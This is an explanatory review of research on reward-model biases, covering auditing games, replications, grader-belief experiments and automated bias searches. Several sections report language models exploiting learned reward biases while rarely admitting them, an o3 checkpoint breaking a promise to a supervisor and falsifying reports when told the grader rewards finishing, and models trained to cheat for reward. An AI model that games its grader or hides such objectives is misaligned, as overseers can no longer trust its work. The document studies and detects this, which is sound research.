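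Another test used biases not among the 52. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a preference for the word "riveting", and then asked it about an unrelated article. As training progressed, the model became more likely to exploit the new bias when the news report attributed it to reward models than when it attributed the same preference to others, such as mathematicians or physicists. This difference also grew in the version trained without the documents, though less on average, and the researchers don't know why.

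### Could auditors find the biases?

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to explain the extra rhymes as an attempt to exploit reward model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases. The model rarely mentioned them when asked about its own behaviour.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 came from the synthetic set. Two of them also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about reward model biases:

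| Team | Access | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed after more than 14 | Failed after more than 70 |

The researchers had the full list of biases, so they could calculate each team's recall, which is impossible with a real reward model. The first three teams each found more than 90% of the biases, and the fourth found less than 15%.

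The successful teams all relied on the synthetic documents. Once a team had found a few of them, it could search for the rest or ask the model to list the biases. No document lists the undiscovered biases of a real reward model, so the same methods would probably work less well on one than they did in the game.

The result is also weak evidence about which method is best. Team 1 found the documents by looking for features that were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for text with a similar meaning would have ranked one of the synthetic documents 20th. With only four teams, which varied in size and experience, luck could explain much of the difference in speed.

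### Does the result hold in another model?

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025) and released the model and data. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled six responses, counted the biases each exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring with the two lowest.

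DPO made both the rewarded and the held-out biases more common, which supports the original finding. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring responses increased the rewarded biases but reduced the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach a model not to exploit that bias.

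The test with news articles gave a weaker result. The Llama model exploited new biases only slightly more when an article attributed them to reward models, and the difference could be due to chance. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run another auditing game, so the replication doesn't test whether auditors could find the biases.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

In the auditing game, researchers deliberately trained a model to act on information about its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested whether other training can produce the same tendency. They used synthetic documents to give models false beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

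Changing one belief would not be enough. If the documents claim that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code, a model might infer that users prefer them too and adopt them to help users. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on documents in which the grader disagreed with someone else, such as the developer. For one copy, the grader preferred double quotation marks and the developer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then calculated:

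gap = rate of double quotation marks in the first copy − rate in the second copy

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the developer. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. But on three other coding tests, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. The researchers think this version had learned its target less well than the others.

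They next tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

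| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to the documents' claims about the grader. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result. On coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

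Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward on coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These experiments simulate beliefs about a reward rather than the reward itself. They suggest that a policy may exploit a bias because it has learned that the bias exists, even if it has never been rewarded for exploiting it. But the documents described the grader's preferences explicitly and repeatedly, and a policy in ordinary training might never form such clear or accurate beliefs about its reward model's biases.

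### What can each design show?

| Design | What the researchers fix | What it can show | What it can't show about natural biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model (Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues) | The true standard | When a higher proxy score stops bringing real improvement | Which attributes the proxy overvalues, or which biases the gold model shares with it |
| Contaminated training data (Shuieh and colleagues) | The misleading pattern and how many examples contain it | How accuracy changes as contamination increases | How common such patterns are in real preference data |
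| Invented biases (Marks and colleagues; Sheshadri and colleagues) | The full list of biases and the reward for each | Whether unrewarded biases spread and, in the original game, what share auditors find | How easily auditors would find biases that no document describes |
| Contrasting beliefs (Højmark and colleagues) | What the documents claim about the grader | Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader | Whether ordinary training gives a policy accurate beliefs about its reward model's biases |

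## How are unknown biases found in a real reward model?

Most audits start from a list of suspected biases, such as length or hedging, and can find only what is on the list. Wang and colleagues instead had language models propose biases to test. They applied this search to Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader that Fein and colleagues also audited, and ten of the proposed biases passed their statistical tests. One was a preference for triple spaces between words, which few auditors would have thought to test.

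### The search, step by step

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or opinions about politicians, and generated prompts for each. The search then ran separately on each topic:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, wrote responses to the prompts, and the reward model scored them.
2. A language model read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and described features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers merged similar descriptions to leave 64 attributes.
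3. A language model rewrote responses to add each attribute. The reward model scored the resulting counterfactual pairs, and the researchers dropped up to 40% of the attributes, starting with those of lowest bias strength.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, compared the two versions in each pair. The researchers dropped up to 30% of the attributes, starting with those the judge liked most.
5. From the rest, they kept the 16 with the best trade-off between high bias strength and a low win rate with the judge.
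6. A language model proposed four variations on each of the 16, using the results so far. The old and new attributes then went back to step 3.

After five rounds of testing, ten attributes remained for each topic. The judge was the main expense, so it made sense to test attributes on the reward model first.

In step 2, the researchers reversed the scores, so the responses with the highest reward appeared to have the lowest. A language model asked to explain low scores tends to look for faults, and the search is meant to find faults in highly rewarded responses.

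Step 5 selects attributes without deciding how many reward points a given drop in the judge's win rate is worth. Suppose that attribute A has a bias strength of 2.0 and a win rate of 40%, B has 1.0 and 10%, and C has 0.8 and 30%. B beats C on both measures because it has a higher bias strength and a lower win rate. No attribute beats A or B on both, so those two form the first group, called the Pareto frontier. The researchers took every attribute in the first group, then found the next group among the remaining attributes, and continued until they had 16.

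### When does a candidate count as a bias?

A candidate counts as a bias if its bias strength is positive and its win rate with the judge is below one half. The search covers about 320 attributes per topic on small batches of prompts, so some will meet both conditions by chance. After a first round of validation, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. Wang and colleagues tested these on held-out prompts, with rewrites by GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

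One rewriter might make an unintended change that raises the reward, so the researchers required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. For each condition, they took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied it by 17 to allow for the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01, so the second-smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0003.

Ten candidates, from five topics, passed for both conditions. The ranges show the averages for the three rewriters:

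| Topic | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events | Quotes a named official or agency without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical or abstract terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously from interactions | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Politics | Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
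| Politics | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
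| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Two of the ten attributes, gathering evidence and getting caught, have weaker support than the rest. The researchers required at least two of the three rewriters to meet each condition, but they didn't have to be the same two for both. For these two attributes, only one rewriter's versions both raised the reward and lost with the judge. A second rewriter's versions raised the reward, but the judge chose them slightly more than half the time. The third's versions lost with the judge but didn't clearly raise the reward. For each of the other eight attributes, at least two rewriters' versions met both conditions.

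### How much depends on the judge?

Of the seven candidates that failed, three failed only because of the judge. One of these was ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", which raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, while the judge was split exactly 50–50 each time. This counts as a bias only under the wider definition, which includes attributes the judge has no preference about, but under that definition it is one of the clearest cases in the study.

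Which candidates passed also depends on the judge's preferences. Of the ten that did, suggesting a mental health professional had the largest effect. When a user insisted that contrails were a cover for population control, some rewrites added this suggestion to a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred the version without it. Some people would find the suggestion condescending and others might find it kind, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the responses. Comparing 100 pairs for each of the ten attributes would take only 1,000 comparisons per rater.

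Relying on one judge can also hide biases, because the search drops an attribute at step 4 if the judge shares the reward model's preference for it. This is a particular worry for sycophancy, which the language-model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study strongly favoured. Using judges from several developers would help with the quirks of any one model, though not with preferences that they all share. Fein and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions with known answers, but this works only for attributes that can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Their method couldn't show whether a disclaimer about objectivity makes a political answer worse.

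### Synthetic prompts and one-line refusals

The prompts may not resemble what users ask, and some don't fit their topic. Of five randomly selected prompts published for the topic of unethical behaviour, one asks whether public libraries offer free films and another asks about streaming legally on public Wi-Fi. A checklist for reporting the user's behaviour to the police would be absurd in those answers, so prompts like these could exaggerate how strongly the judge penalises the checklist in answers to requests to cheat or steal.

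The responses are a bigger concern. Many of the published examples start from a one-line refusal. In one example, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original response is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite adds a sentence about mistakes that get people caught, such as nervous behaviour and mismatched identification. The researchers had told the rewriters to keep the length about the same, but this response grew from 5 words to 29.

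The reward model might favour hints about avoiding detection in particular, or it might favour almost anything that makes a refusal less abrupt. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would help distinguish these explanations. The first preference would be a safety problem, but the second may not be.

### Extra spaces between words

The preference for triple spaces doesn't have this difficulty. Adding spaces doesn't change any words, and the three rewriters produced almost identical distributions of reward changes. On questions about politics, the spaces raised the reward by about 1.2 points on average, although the judge chose the version with the extra spaces in only 2% of pairs.

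None of the roughly 250 sampled responses that the researchers checked in this topic had triple spaces. The search's first proposals describe differences among sampled responses, so it must have arrived at triple spaces through the variation step, by repeatedly altering surviving attributes.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Change in reward |
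|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| School maths problems | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explanations of scientific concepts | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect of spacing was clearly positive in 11 topics, clearly negative in 7 and close to zero in 2. Searching each topic separately revealed this bias. Pooling the prompts would have hidden it, because the average effect over all 20 topics is only +0.07.

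It is not known why the effect changes sign. The topics with negative effects are mostly requests for a finished piece of work, such as an email or a web page, while several topics with positive effects tend to produce refusals and disclaimers. Perhaps odd spacing makes a response harder for the reward model to recognise, which would pull low scores up and high scores down. If so, the change in reward should depend on the original score within each topic as well as between topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that research on the reward model's internal workings could target low-level biases like this one.

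### Invented details

On prompts about plausible but made-up events, the search found a preference for unsourced quotations. One prompt was a question about whether an update to the video game *Elden Ring* secretly let console and PC users play together. The original response was that this couldn't be verified. One rewrite adds the quotation "No crossplay changes" and attributes it to FromSoftware, the game's developer. Such additions raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the judge chose the responses containing them in at most 18% of pairs.

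A second candidate bias was a preference for responses that claim to have run a search and report what it found. Adding such a claim raised the reward by 2.68 points with one rewriter but by only 0.19 and 0.67 with the other two, and the candidate failed the test. The judge was also inconsistent, choosing one rewriter's fake searches 56% of the time and another's 34%. A judge that can't check whether a search took place may mistake a fake one for real work.

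In a separate case study, the researchers examined whether Skywork-Llama-8B favours invented content. Responses that invent details also tend to answer questions that other responses decline, so a reward model might simply favour answering. The researchers therefore told the rewriters not to change whether a response refused or complied. They conclude that the model often mistakenly favours invented content.

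It is less clear how broad the preference is. Wang and colleagues warn that a description found by the search may capture only a special case of a more general bias, or something that usually accompanies it. Unsourced quotations are one kind of invention, and the weak result for fake searches suggests that the reward model doesn't favour every kind equally. Training it to penalise unsourced quotations might leave any preference for invented statistics in place. Testing related attributes, such as made-up dates, statistics and book titles, would show how far the preference extends.

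### Does repeated refinement help?

The researchers compared three ways of testing 320 attributes per topic. The first was the five-round search described above. The second used three rounds, with eight variations on each survivor. The third tested all 320 in a single batch of 64 initial proposals and four variations on each. It differed from the other two mainly in that the language model wrote the variations before seeing any test results.

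Counting the biases found would reward a search for finding the same one in ten different wordings. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the attributes by bias strength and discounted each according to its similarity to the stronger ones:

score = sum of [bias strength × (1 − greatest similarity to any stronger attribute)]

For example, two attributes with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 together score 2.0 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.3. If they were unrelated, they would score 3.5.

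The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the single batch. However, the researchers ran each configuration only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed validation. They say firm conclusions would need more runs. Separately, the triple spaces suggest that refinement is useful, since they were absent from the responses the search started with.

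### Learning to explain rewards from feedback

Wang and colleagues' search produces a list of biases and has to start again for each new topic. RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a language model to propose, for any pair of responses, attributes that might explain why one scored higher than the other.

The researchers had GPT-4o explain 4,825 response pairs and trained a smaller model to imitate it. They then sampled explanations from this model for another 4,000 pairs and tested each one in both directions. A rewriter added the attribute named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Explanations that passed both tests became the chosen examples for DPO, and an equal number that failed at least one became the rejected examples.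 This trained the smaller model to favour explanations that match the reward model's behaviour.

The table shows how often explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs, for three reward models. The RewardExplainer rows are for a version with 4 billion parameters:

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2, 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
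| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| RewardExplainer after feedback | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Feedback helped with every reward model, and three training runs for RM-Mistral-7B gave similar results. But even the best version failed more often than it passed, though any change in the right direction counted as a pass.

The explanations were much better at describing the pairs than at identifying what caused the scores. For FsfairX, a judge that saw only one explanation and the two responses picked the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. A judge can use an explanation such as "uses numbered steps" to tell two responses apart even if the steps didn't affect the score. A language model asked why a reward model preferred a response will probably give many explanations of this kind.

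### From explanations to suspected biases

To look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs. They kept an explanation only if it passed both rewriting tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results into six suspected biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance;
- using formal or prestigious language;
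- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- broadening the answer beyond the question;
- using more decisive wording;
- adding precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence".

The last one contrasts with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models heavily penalise "I'm not entirely sure". The two studies used different reward models, but the results may also differ because a precise percentage sounds more expert than a vague doubt.

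Using human preferences avoids relying on a single language-model judge, but it is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' comparison. People may have rejected a formal response because it was wrong, not because it was formal. The disagreement shows that the reward model misjudged that pair, but not that the attribute made the response worse. The sample is also small. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, all six suspected biases would come from about a dozen pairs.

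Retraining gives some further evidence. He and colleagues added the suspected biases to rejected responses, mixed these examples with ordinary preference data and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. The control was fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data alone. On JudgeBiasBench, which tests susceptibility to biases, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for the control. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially appealing answers, it rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the control reached 76.2%, so further training on ordinary data alone produced most of the gain. For the Skywork model, the targeted examples beat the control by less than half a point on each test.

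### Failing examples and internal features

Adversarial searches look for individual responses that a reward model scores wrongly. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to steer a language model as it writes, to look for good responses that get low rewards, such as harmless answers, and bad responses that get high ones. This search doesn't need a list of suspected attributes. The researchers then add the failures to the training data, and report that this improved robustness by 35–45% on average.

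*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a method called Adv-RM to find low-quality responses that leading reward models scored highly. Adv-RM compares several reward models, so it can miss a response that all of them overrate, which is a real limitation if the models have inherited the same preferences from a shared starting model. Adv-RM also takes about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

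These searches produce a collection of examples. The appendices of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, for instance, list bad responses that the reward model accepted and good ones that it rejected. Such examples prove that the reward model makes mistakes, and they can be used to retrain it, but they don't show what the mistakes have in common. To find out whether a failure belongs to a wider bias, someone has to propose a description of that bias and test it on other responses. Wang and colleagues automated both of these steps. One could combine the two approaches by giving the failing examples to the language model that proposes attributes.

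Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for biases in reward models' internal features. *SteerRM* had some success with formatting, but the search is harder when no particular bias is suspected. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) doubted that their implementation, which had missed some features that affected the reward, would find unknown biases across a large dataset. Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach and found it less productive than asking a language model for hypotheses, though both groups thought the approach could be improved.

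### Would a policy ever show these biases?

Wang and colleagues' search can't be used to answer this, because its rewriters create responses that a policy might never write. But this also lets the search measure biases toward features that are missing from the sampled responses. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, so the reward gap for triple spaces would have been impossible to estimate from them.

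The ten confirmed attributes varied widely in how often they appeared before rewriting. Praise for vigilance appeared in 33% of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories, and encouragement to gather evidence in 16.5%. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the answers about invented events. The triple spaces and the checklist for reporting the user never appeared.

Under the optimal-policy formula, these differences can matter more than bias strength. Suppose an attribute adds its bias strength to the reward of every response that has it, and those responses are otherwise typical. At β = 5, an attribute worth 1.2 points that starts in one response in a million would reach only about 0.04% of responses. An attribute worth 0.5 points that starts in 33% of responses would reach about 86%. Praise for vigilance, one of the weakest biases in the table, could therefore affect far more answers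 than triple spaces.

Stronger optimisation narrows the difference. At β = 10, the rarer attribute rises to 14% under the same formula, provided it appears during training at all. Wang and colleagues argue that rare biases are still worth finding because it is hard to predict whether they will emerge during optimisation. The frequencies they report come from a mixture of six models, none of which they trained against Skywork-Llama-8B, so a developer would need to remeasure them in the policy about to be trained.

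## Can hypotheses about biases be generated and tested without a real reward model?

Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics for biases in the benchmark leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and 13 produced no candidates for the final test. The reward model may have no biases on those topics, but the search would also have found nothing if the language model that proposes attributes had missed the right ones, if the rewriter had failed to add them cleanly, or if the judge had shared the reward model's preferences.

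Researchers can test hypothesis generation without a real reward model, because this step needs only responses and scores. They can add a known bias to the scores and see whether the language model names it, without using a rewriter or a judge. On a real reward model, hypothesis generation is harder to check because nobody knows which biases the language model should have proposed. The rewriter and judge are easier to check, because researchers can read the rewriter's pairs and compare the judge's judgments with people's.

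The search can't find biases that the proposing step misses. If that step identifies half of the biases and the later steps confirm 80% of those, the search's recall is 40%. Better rewriting and judging could raise that to 50% at most.

### A bias added to the scores

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with three attributes that a simple pattern search can detect:

- an affirmative opening, such as "Sure" or "Certainly";
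- section headers;
- bulleted or numbered lists.

In the full search, a bias is a disagreement between the reward model and the judge. In this test, one ordinary reward model played both roles, and the researchers created the disagreement themselves:

score as the reward model = R + b × g + noise

score as the judge = R − b × g + noise

R is the original score, g is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the injected bias. With b = 1, a response with the attribute scores 2 points higher in one role than in the other, before noise. The noise comes from a normal distribution and represents the effects of all other attributes.

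The researchers first injected a bias toward affirmative openings and varied the noise while keeping b fixed. The language model could propose relevant attributes even when the bias was very small compared with the noise.

They then used all three attributes on various topics, chosen so that the share of responses with the attribute varied widely. The language model succeeded most often when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it. This makes sense, because it compares several responses to the same prompt and needs to see both kinds. If it saw eight at a time, the chance of a contrast would be:

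| Share of responses with the attribute | Chance that a group of eight includes both kinds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Both results are imprecise because each condition had only ten trials. Five successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%, and even ten in ten give one of 72% to 100%. The second experiment also varied the share by switching attributes and topics, so some of the differences could arise because lists are easier to notice than openings. Mixing responses with and without one attribute in fixed proportions, on a single topic, would isolate the effect of the share.

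### Did the language model use the scores?

If noise almost hides the bias, the scores give little evidence about which attribute to propose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model doesn't propose only attributes that separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. It may also describe any difference that is easy to see, such as whether a response begins with "Sure".

The language model's hypotheses may also come from its training data. The researchers didn't mention reward models in the prompt, to avoid steering it towards biases described in that data, but a capable model could infer the purpose from scored chatbot responses. Formatting biases are among the best known in reward models, so recall may be lower for less familiar ones.

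If the reward model already gave higher scores to responses with affirmative openings, the language model might be responding to that difference instead of the injected one.

Proposing attributes without regard to the scores may be fine, since the later steps test every proposal. A language model that listed every visible difference would have excellent recall but would require more testing. However, the full search starts with only 64 attributes per topic, so obvious differences could crowd out subtle ones.

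Wang and colleagues infer that their search probably hasn't missed "any obvious and pervasive biases". The test gives some support for this, but it says little about rare or unfamiliar biases. It also leaves out the later rounds of the search, which can find biases that the initial proposals missed. Triple spaces, for example, descended from a proposal about typing errors, which the language model made after seeing one response with a typo:

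| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1st variation | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2nd variation | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3rd variation | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a recall test limited to initial proposals would have counted this as a miss.

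### Controls with random scores and arbitrary attributes

A simple control would be to give the language model the same responses with random scores. Any attribute it names then owes nothing to the scores, and comparing the two conditions would show what the scores contribute:

| Names the attribute when the scores favour it | Names it when the scores are random | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | It uses the scores |
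| Often | Often | It names the attribute regardless |
| Rarely | Rarely | It misses the bias |

Ten trials would be too few for this comparison, because distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 50% one takes about 40 trials in each condition. Researchers could also reverse the injected bias, so that responses with affirmative openings score lower. A language model that still associated those openings with high scores would not be using the scores.

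Another control would use attributes that nobody associates with reward models, such as mentioning an animal or having an even number of sentences. An animal is much easier to notice than sentence parity, so using both would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of visibility. The 52 invented biases that Marks and colleagues used in their auditing game could be a starting point, although newer language models may have been trained on text about them. Each attribute should appear in a similar share of responses, since that share seems to affect recall.

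None of these controls needs a real reward model. The score can be a random number plus a bonus for the attribute, which also removes any influence from a reward model's existing preferences. The test would also take few resources, because it needs no judge.

Random scores are much simpler than real ones, however, and a harder test should include misleading correlations. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) does this with tables of data instead of text, planting 351 hypotheses in 15 simulated datasets. One example hypothesis is that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The datasets also include decoys, variables that may correlate with a cause but have no effect of their own.

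The best method found 51% of the planted hypotheses, and 47% of its distinct proposals held up when the researchers changed the relevant variables in the simulation. In most failures, the method found a relevant variable but described its effect or the conditions for that effect incorrectly. A search for reward model biases could similarly detect that spacing matters but miss that the effect reverses between topics. Researchers could add a decoy to a text test by using responses where lists usually accompany section headers, rewarding only the headers, and checking which attribute the language model names.

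### Hypotheses from preference data

Researchers can also look for hypotheses in the data that a reward model will learn from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
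2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. A smaller model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices when the difference in length is held constant.

The first two steps list ways in which the responses differ, without using the raters' choices. The third step uses those choices to find which differences predict the winner. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed the check in the second step.

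The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features that predicted raters' choices:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
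| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The sustainability result shows how such a list can suggest a bias before anyone trains a reward model. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain why they rejected responses that raised sustainability. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators may have been right to reject those responses, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

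### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model fine-tuned on each dataset to see how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over chance.

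The share ranged from 93% in Chatbot Arena to 30% in HH-RLHF. The list of features therefore omits most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF, and some of what it omits could be bias.

Community Alignment also includes annotators' own explanations of their choices. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features. The rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so the matching was fairly lenient, but the difference is large.

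A language model can also propose explanations directly from preference pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to turn preference data into a short list of written principles. The method was tested partly on synthetic preferences with known principles, as in a recall test. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method on five datasets, using the ten leading features from each method on each dataset. Of the 50 features per method, 43 of their own and 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI* significantly predicted the raters' choices. When both sets were put into one regression, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each method had found something the other missed.

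These features correlate with the raters' choices, but Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of the features caused those choices. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal, as in the greeting example.

One experiment shows that a pattern found this way can influence a reward model. In Chatbot Arena, raters often chose a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. A reward model trained on these data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts of the benchmark. The experiment links the labels to the reward model's behaviour more directly than the regression does, though the researchers didn't test refusals on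 counterfactual pairs.

### Hypotheses from the task alone

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) generate hypotheses about biases without looking at any scores, preferences or responses. They studied language models that make yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions, and looked for influences on those decisions that the models don't mention in their reasoning.

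For each task, the researchers sorted the applications into ten groups and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications and proposed concepts that might sway a biased decision-maker. It was not given the decisions of the models under investigation. For each concept, o3 also described how to make that concept more or less prominent in an application, and another model used these descriptions to write pairs of applications.

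The researchers removed duplicates and concepts that the rewriter couldn't change cleanly, then tested the rest on seven models:

| Task | Concepts proposed | Concepts tested | Biases reported per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 260 | 90 | 1 to 6 |
| Loans | 256 | 152 | 1 to 4 |
| University admissions | 131 | 79 | 0 to 4 |

The final numbers are small mainly because the researchers discarded any concept that a model often gave as a reason for its decisions. In six of the seven models, 372 combinations of concept and model passed this filter, and 49 (13%) showed a significant effect. The tests therefore did not confirm most of these plausible proposals, though they were strict and may have missed some real but small effects.

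The search found preferences for female applicants and for applicants from ethnic minorities, which earlier researchers had identified by hand in the hiring data. Finding these isn't a strong test of the proposing step, because the prompt told o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes. The search also found less expected preferences, including one for Spanish speakers in a job that didn't require Spanish.

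### Testing the steps after the proposal

Arcuschin and colleagues also injected biases, but they tested the half of the search that Wang and colleagues' test does not cover. They secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise each of 20 concepts in loan applications and to hide this in its reasoning. The search detected 34 of the 40 biases and identified the correct direction for all 34. In the other six cases, it misclassified the concept as one the model had mentioned as a reason.

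The researchers chose all 20 concepts from ones the search had already proposed, so the 85% detection rate applies only to biases that the proposing step can name. They acknowledge that the search can't find any others.

A single search can miss a bias that other runs find. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time, preferences for fluent English and a formal tone four times, and a preference for minority applicants twice. If a search has a 40% chance of finding a bias, one run will miss it 60% of the time, and three independent runs will all miss it about 22% of the time.

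The same approach could be adapted to reward models by giving a language model only the prompts and asking which features of a response might sway a biased rater. The language model could propose features that none of the sampled responses contain, which the sparse-feature method can't do. But this approach would miss any feature the language model didn't suggest.

### Why must each proposal be tested on the real reward model?

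A hypothesis that is right for one model can be wrong for another, even on the same task. Arcuschin and colleagues found that formal writing in loan applications raised approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in the two Gemma models. They reported no such bias in the other five models.

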